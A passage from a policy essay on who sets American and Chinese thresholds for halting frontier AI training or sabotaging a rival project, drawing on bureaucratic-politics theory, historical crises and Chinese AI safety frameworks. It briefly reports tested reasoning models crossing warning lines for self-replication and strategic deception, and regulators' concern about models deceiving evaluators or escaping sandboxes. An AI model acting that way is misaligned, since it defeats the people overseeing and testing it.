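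A state could also end up with a lower threshold for attacking a rival than for halting its own companies. Halting every company might require a new law, and therefore the consent of Congress as well as the president, while a secret cyberattack on a rival might need the consent of very few people. If a national halt required all five actors to agree and the leader could order an attack alone, the state would attack a rival's project at capability 60 but let its own companies continue to 70. The rival could fairly call this hypocrisy, even if everyone in the attacking state was sincere.

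It is reasonable to use different rules for stopping a training run and for launching an attack. A company that halts unnecessarily loses time and money, but it can restart. An unnecessary attack on a nuclear-armed country could kill millions of people and can't be undone. A country might therefore let any one of several people stop its own training run but require several people to agree before it attacks. This would make dangerous mistakes less likely, but it would also weaken the threat of sabotage on which MAIM relies.

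### Whether a group has a judgement at all

All these rules assume that counting the votes gives the group a coherent view of the danger. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain why it may not. Suppose three government bodies must decide whether to halt an AI project. They agree to halt it only if the system could escape control and an escape would be irreversible.

| Body | Could the system escape control? | Would an escape be irreversible? | Halt? |
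|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each body's answers are consistent. Yet most bodies believe the system could escape, most believe an escape would be irreversible, and most reject the halt that the group agreed should follow from those two beliefs. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

Changing the voting method doesn't remove the problem. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, gives each member equal weight and treats all questions alike. A group has to give up one of these conditions. It could vote only on the two factual questions and let the answers determine the decision, which would stop the project, or it could vote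 only on the halt, which would let the project continue. The official who decides what to put to the vote could therefore determine the outcome without changing anybody's opinion.

The same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose A puts the chance of an escape at 40% and the chance that an escape would be irreversible at 50%. B's figures are 40% and 10%, and C's are 8% and 50%. Multiplying each pair gives an overall risk of 20% for A and 4% for both B and C. If the group takes the middle estimate of the overall risk, it gets 4%. If it takes the middle answer to each question and then multiplies, it gets 40% times 50%, or 20%. With a risk tolerance of 10%, the group would continue under the first method and halt under the second.

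The bodies may avoid the dilemma by talking to one another. B might know a way to shut down an escaped system, which C hasn't considered, and C might know of a barrier to escape that B hasn't considered. If they convinced each other, both would answer no to both questions, and the group would have a consistent reason to continue. But secrecy could prevent that conversation, especially if B were an intelligence agency and C a company.

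### Israel in 2010

Bargaining can be hard to tell from ordinary advice, as a dispute over preparing an attack shows. In November 2012, the Israeli television programme *Uvda* reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Defence Minister Ehud Barak had met resistance two years earlier when they ordered preparations for a possible strike on Iran's nuclear sites. Much of the public record consists of that programme and what the participants told it.

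The participants agree on the outline of events. According to The Independent's *Israel stepped back from brink of war with Iran in 2010*, Barak confirmed that after a ministerial meeting he and Netanyahu told the army's chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, and the head of the foreign intelligence service Mossad, Meir Dagan, to put the military on a high alert known as "P Plus". Both men objected. Naharnet's *TV* reports that the military did not carry out the order and that the leaders later rescinded it. Israel did not attack Iran in 2010.

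Accounts of the reasons differ. Barak said that Ashkenazi had told him the army lacked the operational capability for a successful strike, according to The Forward's *Israeli Army Resisted March to Iran War*. According to *Uvda*, Ashkenazi warned that Israel's enemies would notice the alert and might respond in a way that led to war (described in Maclean's *Israeli PM was ready to attack Iran nuclear program*). Dagan thought that only the security cabinet, a larger group of ministers, could approve a step that might start a war, and he accused Netanyahu and Barak of trying to "steal" the decision. East Idaho News' *Israel Ordered Iran Strike Preparations in 2010, Says New Report* records that Barak denied the alert made war inevitable.

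The argument may not have been about whether to attack. Global Issues' *Netanyahu's 2010 Order Was Not a Move to War on Iran* (2012) points out that Ashkenazi and Barak both seem to have treated the alert itself as the issue. Israel National News adds that the two chiefs opposed the order but did not refuse to obey it.

If Barak's account is right, the episode fits the leader-centred view fairly well, because the leaders changed their own minds after learning that the army wasn't ready. On Dagan's account, the important veto player was the security cabinet, and the chiefs were defending its rights. Ashkenazi and Dagan would have been veto players themselves only if Netanyahu and Barak still wanted the alert but gave it up because the chiefs wouldn't cooperate, and the public evidence doesn't establish that this happened.

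Later events give the bargaining view some further support. Dagan left his post in late 2010 and Ashkenazi in 2011, but Israel did not start bombing Iran's nuclear sites until June 2025, when Netanyahu was again prime minister. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak said that a plan to attack in 2011 had failed because two ministers, Moshe Yaalon and Yuval Steinitz, withdrew their support. This is again one participant's account, but if it is true, replacing the security chiefs was not enough to let Netanyahu order an attack on his own.

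Ashkenazi's warning about the alert would matter for AI too, because preparations to sabotage a data centre might alarm a rival into moving its project or attacking first. So the people responsible for those preparations could affect the risk of war before the leader had decided whether to attack.

### Whether presidents bargain with people they can dismiss

Krasner (1972) attacked Allison most directly, in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* He argued that a president isn't just one player among several, because the president chooses most of the other players and sets the rules. Department heads tend to share the president's values because he appoints people who do, and he can dismiss those who disagree too much. The president also decides whom to listen to. Kennedy relied heavily on his brother Robert during the missile crisis, though Robert's job as attorney general gave him no claim to a part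 in it.

Krasner also doubted that officials' jobs explain their opinions, an idea Allison had popularised with the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert McNamara ran the Defense Department but was much less eager to use force than the generals below him. Kennedy ruled out doing nothing or relying on diplomacy, which Krasner considered the most important decision of the crisis. When a missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, the president's advisers decided to bomb the site responsible, but Kennedy overruled them.

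Krasner also objected on political grounds that if nobody can control what the government does, voters have no reason to punish a president for it. A president who let an AI project go too far could then blame the agencies and companies for a decision he could have changed. This is a good reason to be suspicious when leaders say they had no control, although it doesn't show that they always had it.

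He conceded two points that matter for AI. A president short of time may have to accept the options officials have already prepared. And Kennedy found it very difficult to control how the Navy carried out the blockade, even though he gave it nearly all his attention. Allison suspected but couldn't prove that the Navy never followed Kennedy's order to move the blockade closer to Cuba. The Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to surface while Kennedy didn't know it had made contact with Soviet vessels.

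Krasner concluded that a country should stay well away from a danger whose approach its leader can't fully control. With AI, this would mean ordering a halt early. Suppose a model's capability rises by five points between the president's order and the time engineers carry it out. A president whose threshold is 60 would have to give the order at 55, because an order given at 60 would stop the model at 65.

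Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examine whether Allison's conclusions follow from his assumptions. They ask why a president would bargain with subordinates, since bargaining makes him look weaker and treats their disagreement as legitimate. They answer that he may have to if subordinates have powerful supporters elsewhere, particularly in Congress. Subordinates may also know things he doesn't, but then they would do better to influence what he hears than to bargain openly, because open bargaining would alert him that they were hiding something.

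They also criticise Allison for confusing different goals with different beliefs. People who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it will usually try to persuade one another, and they may argue fiercely without bargaining. A heated meeting about AI is therefore poor evidence that the threshold comes from bargaining. In the invented example, the safety team and the executives differ only in their risk estimates, so a convincing test could settle their dispute. The executives and the leader differ only in how much risk they will tolerate, so they would have to bargain, perhaps by having the government compensate the company for lost sales.

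Bendor and Hammond find little bargaining in Allison's own account of the missile crisis. Kennedy's advisers mostly argued about what would work, and Allison gives no evidence that Kennedy preferred something other than the blockade. That makes it hard to call the blockade a result that nobody intended.

One criticism of the organisational-process model is that routines don't always make a government slow or stupid. Several teams working separately can be more reliable than any one of them, as the US Navy found when it had several groups develop the same part for its Polaris missile. Suppose three independent teams test an AI system, and each has a 60% chance of noticing if it could escape. If any one team can order a halt, the chance of stopping a dangerous system is about 94%. But if each team also has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of halting a safe system is about 27%.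 Requiring two of the three to agree cuts the chance of halting a safe system to about 3%, but it also cuts the chance of stopping a dangerous one to about 65%. The decision rule can therefore affect how accurate a state's judgement is, as well as how cautious.

Supporters of the bargaining view can accept much of this criticism where officials are concerned and reply that it doesn't apply to companies. A president can't dismiss the chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic as he can his defence secretary. The companies have their own money, lawyers and allies in Congress, and they know more about their models than the president does. These are close to the conditions under which Bendor and Hammond expect subordinates to have power over a president, and the companies aren't even his subordinates. The bargaining view is therefore more convincing about halting American AI development than about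 attacking a foreign project, where most of the people involved take orders from the president.

The scope for bargaining also depends on the president's attention. Krasner allowed that agencies can make policy when the president isn't interested. In a 1975 study of foreign policy cited by Bendor and Hammond, the political scientist Wilfrid Kohl found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention or had no clear preference. A president who thinks about AI mostly as a race that America must win may have a clear preference about speed but none about what probability of losing control would be too high. Officials and companies could then bargain over the threshold until a crisis brought it to his attention.

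### How to tell bargaining from a leader's decision

An American halt at capability 60 could mean that the leader decides alone or that four of the five actors must agree. A change in another actor's threshold could show which rule applies. For example, if the intelligence agency's threshold rose from 50 to 65 while the leader's stayed at 60, the country would still halt at 60 if the leader decided alone, but at 65 if four actors had to agree.

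This comparison could mislead, because the agency might have raised its threshold after finding reassuring evidence that also persuaded the leader. A change in someone's powers would be a better test. If Congress allowed an independent regulator to stop training runs, and companies then had to halt earlier even though the president and the evidence about the danger had not changed, the leader's judgement could not explain the difference.

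For a single decision, the most useful evidence would be a record of what the president wanted before he consulted anyone. If he wanted a complete halt but settled for a partial one because the companies threatened to sue, that would be bargaining. If instead a briefing convinced him that the smaller training runs were safe, the decision would still be his. The government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and lifted the restrictions within weeks. This could fit either description, since officials may have got what they wanted or given way.

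Some bargaining would leave no public trace. A president may never order a halt to AI training if he expects a court to overturn the order, as the Supreme Court overturned Truman's seizure of the steel mills. He would then appear to have a high threshold, even though he held back because his legal position was weak. Private records or later testimony might reveal the real reason, though participants' memories in the Israeli case had diverged widely after only two years.

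The Super Intelligence Force's report, expected around February 2027, could provide an earlier and smaller test. Suppose a draft sets a level of risk at which companies must stop training, but the final version leaves it out. If Trump removed it himself, that would support the leader-centred view. If he expressed no opinion and the force dropped it to win over the Pentagon or the companies, bargaining would be the better explanation.

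## Whose judgement counts in China

China looks like the country where one person is most likely to set the threshold. Xi Jinping leads the ruling Communist Party, chairs the commission that commands the armed forces and is head of state. No election or independent court could stop him from closing a data centre.

Xi can set the threshold only if he has formed a judgement about losing control of AI and finds out in time that it applies. There is little public evidence of either. Chinese regulators and researchers have written about the danger in more detail than he has, and it is unclear which of them could stop a training run without him.

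### Who has a formal say

The last column of this table is inferred from each body's role, because China has not published a procedure for halting a dangerous AI project.

| Body | Formal role | What it could most plausibly decide |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and the Politburo, the Party's top leadership | Set policy for the Party, government and army | Any halt, and any attack on a rival's project |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates the internet and public AI services | Whether a company may offer a model to the public |
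| Ministries for industry, science and economic planning | Plan and support AI development | Which projects get state money and computing power |
| Ministry of State Security | Runs espionage and counter-espionage | What leaders learn about foreign AI |
| People's Liberation Army (PLA) | Answers to the Party's military commission, which Xi chairs | How to prepare an attack and use military AI |
| State laboratories, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory | Build and test models | Their own training runs, unless officials intervene |
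| Expert bodies, such as Concordia AI | Research AI safety and advise | Nothing directly, though they can influence risk estimates |
| Private developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek | Train many of the leading models | Their own training runs, unless officials intervene |

The cyberspace regulator has more authority than an ordinary ministry because it is also the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs. But it has no authority over the army, so even a strict regulator could not stop a military project without help from China's top leaders.

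The expert bodies' roles are still changing. China set up a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international organisation would soon replace the association as China's main AI safety body, while the cyberspace regulator kept its influence through the standards committee TC260.

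### What China's leaders have said

The fullest public statement on AI by China's top leaders comes from a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the state media account. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. He spent more of the speech on winning superiority in AI, making China self-reliant in chips and software, and spreading AI through the economy.

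Specialists disagreed about how much his warning meant. In Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a collection of responses to the session, Scott Singer called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that the account of the session gave safety a whole paragraph, when such documents usually give it a sentence or two. Helen Toner thought the message had barely changed since the Politburo's previous session on AI, in 2018. The account did not mention language models or AGI, and the professor who lectured the Politburo worked in an older branch of the field.

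Both readings could be right, since Xi may have become more worried about AI in general without ever considering a system that escapes control. Wagner and Zhou, who saw more concern than Toner did, also noted that Xi named no concrete scenario.

The vocabulary makes his concern harder to judge. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safe" or "secure". In the account, "controllable" describes both AI that people can control and chips and software that don't depend on foreign suppliers. Counting every mention of control as a fear of runaway AI would overstate that fear.

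Xi might also have a different idea of what China would lose. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control, which makes the loss, L, larger in the formula. But the Party also expects AI to help it govern. When Xi spoke to the Politburo about the internet in November 2025, he seemed to see AI more as an aid to the Party's control of online debate than as a threat to it, according to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025).

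Suppose the benefit of continuing is worth 1 and the loss is worth 10, which gives a tolerance of 10%. If Party leaders counted the end of their own rule as a further loss of 10, the tolerance would fall to 5%. If they also thought AI would strengthen their rule, and valued that at 1, the tolerance would go back to 10%. We therefore can't tell from one-party rule whether China's leaders would be more cautious than American ones.

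### What regulators and researchers have published

The cyberspace regulator oversaw a more specific document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released in September 2025. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped write it. According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 calls for human control at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". It also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

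Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory explained the change in a commentary on the regulator's website. China Daily (2025) reports his view that the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that the framework was meant to protect, among other things, humanity's long-term survival.

China probably published this document for domestic use, not just to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer note that officials released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the following week. They also note that the first version led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. Ten days after the second version came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

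The framework is still only guidance, so it does not require anyone to install a circuit breaker. The phrase "extreme situations" also does not specify how likely loss of control must be before someone uses one. Loss of control is one of nearly 30 risks in the framework, and China's binding AI rules have so far mainly covered politically sensitive content. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

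The closest Chinese equivalent to a danger threshold comes from researchers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, with yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable risk. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Its developer should suspend development, deployment or both if the model crosses a red line.

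The laboratory then tested leading models. None crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception. None crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. The yellow and red lines resemble OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, but a laboratory can apply its red lines only to its own work, so this one can't make Alibaba or the PLA stop.

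The security services have said much less publicly about loss of control. The Ministry of State Security's warnings about AI have mostly been about espionage, leaks and tampering with training data. In July 2025 the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, carried a warning that faulty humanoid robots could kill people indiscriminately in combat. Neither the ministry nor the army is known to have published an estimate of how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, and the same is true of American intelligence agencies.

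By 2026 official language had moved much closer to American concerns. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that version 3.0 of the framework covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Version 3.0 also recommends that developers check safety during training. On 1 September the cyberspace regulator urged vigilance about frontier models bypassing sandboxes, the closed environments that limit what they can reach. This is good evidence that China's regulators now recognise the danger, but version 3.0 is guidance too.

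### The Geneva talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials have discussed runaway AI in person, with disappointing results. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had appeared serious about setting up a channel for AI emergencies when Xi met President Joe Biden at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The governments held their first talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

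Reports at the time were more positive. The Japan Times (2024) described seven hours of talks in which about nine officials from each side stressed a shared desire to prevent disasters such as a computer starting a nuclear war. The Chinese summary, translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, called the exchange professional and constructive and also recorded China's "stern stance" on American restrictions. Diplomats have reason to be polite after a first meeting, so the later accounts may be franker, but the participants who have spoken about it by name are American.

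#### Real disagreement

The Chinese officials may have meant what they said. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that China was less convinced than the United States that AGI was coming, and so found misalignment and loss of control "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how it was using AI. Chinese policy had concentrated on applications in manufacturing, robotics and other industries. Rendall and colleagues also find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence.

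Chinese experts' priorities at the time support this explanation. A participant in expert discussions in China and abroad wrote in Geopolitechs that American experts questioned whether China took existential risks seriously, while most Chinese experts were more concerned about their country's right to develop AI. The author thought concrete research was still needed to prove that existential risks existed.

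Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was so uninterested. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China had fallen behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen a different goal. His argument better supports the claim that China wanted AGI than the claim that it saw AGI as dangerous, since a country can want AGI and still think it is unlikely to lose control of it.

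#### The choice of delegates

China may also have sent people who didn't usually negotiate on AI. Yang Tao, who led its delegation, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. According to Geopolitechs, the ministry's arms control department normally handles negotiations on global AI governance. A diplomat responsible for relations with Washington would probably raise the biggest grievance in those relations, whatever China's engineers thought about runaway AI.

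In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. This explains some of what happened, but the mismatch was only partial. The White House (2024) listed China's science ministry, industry ministry, planning commission and cyberspace regulator among the participants. A White House official and an acting State Department envoy led the American side, which raised its own political complaint about China's misuse of AI.

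The list left out the Ministry of State Security and the PLA, although they might be the bodies most involved in sabotaging a rival's project. The White House did not list the Pentagon or any American intelligence agency either. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the Geneva talks about what either country's planners thought.

Somebody in Beijing chose the delegates, so the choice must reflect the leaders' views at least in part. Xi may have wanted a channel for emergencies without thinking that loss of control was a likely emergency. If so, his delegates could have been representing his view accurately when they called loss of control academic.

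#### Bargaining

Seth Center, who led the State Department's side of the talks, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Americans took the leaders' instructions seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Sullivan said that Beijing naturally suspects a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind the United States and ends up with greater concessions.

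A government that feared losing control of AI could still call the danger theoretical, hoping the United States would offer more chips in return for its cooperation. It could also exaggerate its fear to persuade the leading country to slow down. If the Chinese delegates were bargaining, their words are poor evidence of how great they thought the risk was or how much risk China would accept.

But bargaining over chips can't explain everything China did that year. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side already wanted this restraint for its own reasons and that only the timing of the announcement was negotiable. While the dispute over chips continued, China's leaders could still agree with the US about a specific danger they saw as their own problem.

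The evidence for bargaining is the strongest of the three, because China's own summary confirms that its delegates protested about American restrictions. But bargaining and real disagreement could both be true, since officials who thought runaway AI was remote would have lost little by spending the meeting on chips.

The same problem came up in September 2026, when a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about calls to slow frontier AI. The spokesman criticised threat narratives and "vicious competition". Zhao reads this as a reply to the framing used by Anthropic's Dario Amodei rather than a position on slowing down. Amodei's proposal for pacing AI also included stopping chip sales to China, so Beijing could object to it even if it feared losing control of AI. China and the United States have since agreed to a new dialogue, and the United States has proposed that they notify each other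 of certain AI incidents. Center now thinks that more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously.

### Central control and fragmented authority

Even a one-party state may not have a single judgement. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how the Chinese government made decisions about large energy projects. They found that authority below the top leaders was divided among ministries and provinces, which had to bargain. A ministry and a province held the same rank, so neither could give the other a binding order. Political scientists call this pattern fragmented authoritarianism.

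One of their cases was the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze. In 1984 the central government approved in principle a plan with a water level of 150 metres. The city of Chongqing, upstream, wanted 180 metres so that large ships could reach its port. After years of further study and argument, China's legislature approved the dam in 1992 with a level of 175 metres, higher than the central government had first approved. Engineering considerations also affected the choice.

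A Chinese danger threshold could come about in a similar way. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cyberspace regulator would halt an AI project at capability 40, the industry ministry at 70 and Xi at 60. If both bodies had to agree to a halt, the project would continue to 70, unless the regulator took the dispute to Xi, who would stop it at 60.

It would also depend on what he heard. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, China's health minister said in early April that Beijing had had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then revealed that one army hospital alone had treated 60. Later that month the leadership removed the minister and the city's mayor, and Beijing's official count rose from 37 to 339. The top leaders could impose their judgement quickly once they decided to act, but they had lost weeks while local, civilian and military bodies kept or passed on incomplete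 figures.

AI developers and local officials could have similar reasons to understate a danger, such as protecting an investment or avoiding blame. In the example, if Xi received reports that understated capability by ten points, he would not order a halt until actual capability reached 70, even though his threshold was still 60.

Much of this research describes a less centralised China than today's. Since taking power in 2012, Xi has moved decisions from ministries to Party commissions, several of which he chairs himself. Openly resisting the leader is much riskier for an official today than it was for a ministry in the 1980s. But concentrating power may make the reporting problem worse, since people who fear a leader have more reason to hide bad news from him.

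The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because Lieberthal and Oksenberg wrote about fragmentation below the very top. For a decision to attack an American data centre, the leader-centred view fits China at least as well as it fits the United States, since the army answers to Xi and he wouldn't need a legislature's approval. Xi could also order a Chinese company to halt a training run, but until the run came to his attention, developers and lower officials would decide whether it continued.

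### Whether a Chinese developer has held back a model

No leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have paused training or withheld a model because it feared losing control of its AI. American companies announced several such steps in August and September 2026 alone.

The difference is only weak evidence that Chinese developers are less cautious. Center puts their models a few months behind American ones, and some Chinese laboratory leaders have said they lack the computing power to catch up. A company may have a strict threshold that its models haven't reached yet. That threshold could face its first serious test when the company's models match the ones that alarmed OpenAI.

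Outsiders might also be unable to recognise a pause. Zhao notes that Chinese companies may postpone or scale back training when the cost of computing exceeds their funding. If a large run stopped, outsiders would have to work out whether the company feared the model or had run short of money, and the company might prefer not to admit either.

Regulators could hold back a model too. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China may need a security assessment and a filing before launch, and officials can inspect the training data and algorithms. This gives the cyberspace regulator close to a veto over public services. We couldn't infer a danger threshold from a delay, though, because the regulator might be worried about political content.

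That veto has a large gap. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. Zhao points out that publishing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. Once people have copies, the developer can also do little to withdraw the model, so its decision before publication matters more than it would for a model that runs only on the company's own computers.

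Chinese law does not provide for an independent evaluator to remain inside an AI laboratory while it trains a model. If a developer stopped a training run at one of Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines, the outside world would probably learn of it only if the developer or the government announced it or someone leaked it.

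## How well a rival can read a divided state's threshold

If a Chinese developer stopped a training run out of fear, the outside world might never find out. Chinese officials watching the United States see much more, because American companies announce their pauses and American politicians argue in public. They still have to work out where each American actor's threshold lies and which actor will decide. A well-placed spy could learn the thresholds, but even in Washington it may not be settled who will decide until a decision is needed.

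### Why it matters more who decides

Suppose Chinese analysts want to predict the capability at which the United States would halt its own training. Using the thresholds from the invented example, they see a 50% chance that the political leader (60) will make the decision, a 30% chance that the company executives (40) will, and a 20% chance that the military planners (70) will. Their estimate of each threshold has a standard deviation of 5, so the true figure is within five points of the estimate about two-thirds of the time.

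The threshold they should expect is

0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 56

Variance, the average squared distance from that figure, measures how uncertain they are. Their imperfect knowledge of each threshold adds 5² = 25. Not knowing who decides adds

0.5 × (60 − 56)² + 0.3 × (40 − 56)² + 0.2 × (70 − 56)² = 124

The total variance is 149, and 83% of it comes from not knowing who decides. The standard deviation is about 12. A spy who supplied every actor's exact threshold would reduce it only to 11, whereas one who found out who decides would reduce it to 5.

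This uncertainty could prolong a race that both sides would rather stop. Suppose China can't check whether the United States has stopped training, and would pause its own only if it were at least two-thirds sure that the United States had. If the analysts' errors follow a bell curve, the analysts would estimate a 38% chance that American training had stopped by capability 55. They wouldn't be two-thirds sure until about capability 63. If they had known that the executives decide, they would have been two-thirds sure at about 42.

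An attack on a rival's data centre is easier to predict, because no company executive can order one. If the analysts rule out the executives and keep the same odds between the leader and the planners, the variance drops to about 45, and uncertainty about who decides accounts for 45% of that variance. These shares depend on invented odds, but uncertainty about who decides will generally matter more than uncertainty about each actor's threshold when several actors might decide and their thresholds differ by much more than the errors in estimating each one.

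### How disagreement hides a threshold

A rival would have struggled to infer a numerical threshold from American statements in November 2026. At a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence and called the technology "almost completely good". He also said that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Back in Washington on 20 November, he told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. American signals had also conflicted in September, when the two governments were discussing guardrails that Trump rejected in public, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly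 talking AI guardrails* (2026).

Some of this may come from speaking to different audiences. A president can play down a danger to reassure investors and play it up to show that he achieved something at a summit. Neither statement has to match the level of risk at which he would stop a training run, and a foreign analyst can't easily tell which is closer.

Companies send mixed signals too. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, published an essay saying it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. Two months earlier his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

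It can also be hard to tell who made a decision after the government has announced it. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. An outsider who didn't know this might have concluded that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had favoured selling American chips to China, had changed his mind. Asked about disagreements in the cabinet, Bessent said officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". An outsider could therefore attribute the rule to Commerce, the Treasury or Trump.

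In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis uses cases from diplomatic history to argue that states see their rivals as more centralised and coordinated than they are. Officials know about the quarrels and accidents in their own government but mostly see only a rival's actions, so they look for a plan even when those actions came from a mistake, a routine or a compromise.

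Chinese analysts who made this error would assume that the American leader decides everything. They would expect a halt at 60, give or take 5, so the executives' halt at 40 would surprise them and might even make them suspect a trick.

### Khrushchev's two letters

On the evening of 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy received a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Some of Kennedy's advisers suspected that Khrushchev's more hawkish colleagues had overruled him.

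Khrushchev was behind both letters. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), found that by 27 October he thought an American attack was less likely and believed he could get more, so he changed his terms. The advisers saw a division that wasn't there, which is the opposite of the mistake Jervis describes.

When a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, Kennedy and McNamara took it as an escalation ordered by Moscow, but officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission. This was the mistake Jervis describes, of treating an act as the decision of a unified government. Moscow could have made the same mistake about another U-2, which strayed into Soviet airspace that day because of a navigation error. Kennedy reportedly remarked that there was always somebody who didn't get the word. Khrushchev later complained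 to him that Soviet forces might have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

Kennedy's reply to Khrushchev's two letters didn't depend on who had written each one. In public he accepted the terms of the first letter, while his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. A proposal on AI might work similarly. If both the American president and the companies could accept a joint halt, China wouldn't need to know which of them would decide.

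### Whether open opposition makes a threat clearer

Public disagreement can also help a rival judge whether a government's threat is a bluff, according to the political scientist Kenneth Schultz in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998). An opposition party often knows enough about the government's position to tell, and it wants to win the next election. If the threat is a bluff that is likely to fail, the party gains by opposing it, because voters will then blame the government alone. If the threat is likely to succeed, the party does better to support it. The rival can therefore use the party's stance as evidence, since the party has no interest in helping the government bluff.

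Suppose a rival starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that a government is willing to attack. A willing government always threatens, and an unwilling one bluffs 60% of the time. When the rival hears a threat, it should raise its estimate to about 63%. Now suppose the opposition supports 90% of genuine threats but only 20% of bluffs. The rival should then put the chance that the government is willing at about 88% if the opposition supports the threat, and at about 17% if the opposition speaks against it.

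Schultz also expects governments to bluff less if an opposition might expose them, which makes the remaining threats more believable. One of his later examples is the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain demanded that a French expedition leave a fort on the upper Nile. Leading Liberals, then in opposition, backed the Conservative government, and France withdrew.

Schultz's argument could apply to an American threat to sabotage a Chinese AI project. If leading Democrats had seen the intelligence and backed Trump's threat, Beijing would have more reason to believe it. The argument applies less well to a dispute about how likely a system is to escape control. The opposition in Schultz's model reveals what the government is willing to do, while critics of AI mostly reveal their own beliefs about the technology. After Wang's essay appeared, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on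 Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Beijing could learn from this how worried she is, but very little about Trump's threshold.

Elections also give politicians less reason to be accurate about a technical risk. Voters can see within weeks that a threat has failed, but if a politician says that a training run has a 15% chance of ending in disaster and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the estimate was wrong. A party could exaggerate or dismiss the danger for years without voters punishing it.

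An AI company's own safety researchers may come closer to the opposition Schultz has in mind, because they know the model and can judge the executives' claims. If executives announced that a model was safe and their most cautious researchers publicly agreed, that would be useful evidence. If researchers stay silent, outsiders learn little, since confidentiality rules may prevent them from speaking. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers could make others more reluctant to speak, whatever the company's reasons.

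China has no legal opposition party, so Schultz's argument implies that American threats would be easier to read than Chinese ones. Americans would have to rely more on what Beijing did, such as preparing an attack or tightening controls on its own laboratories.

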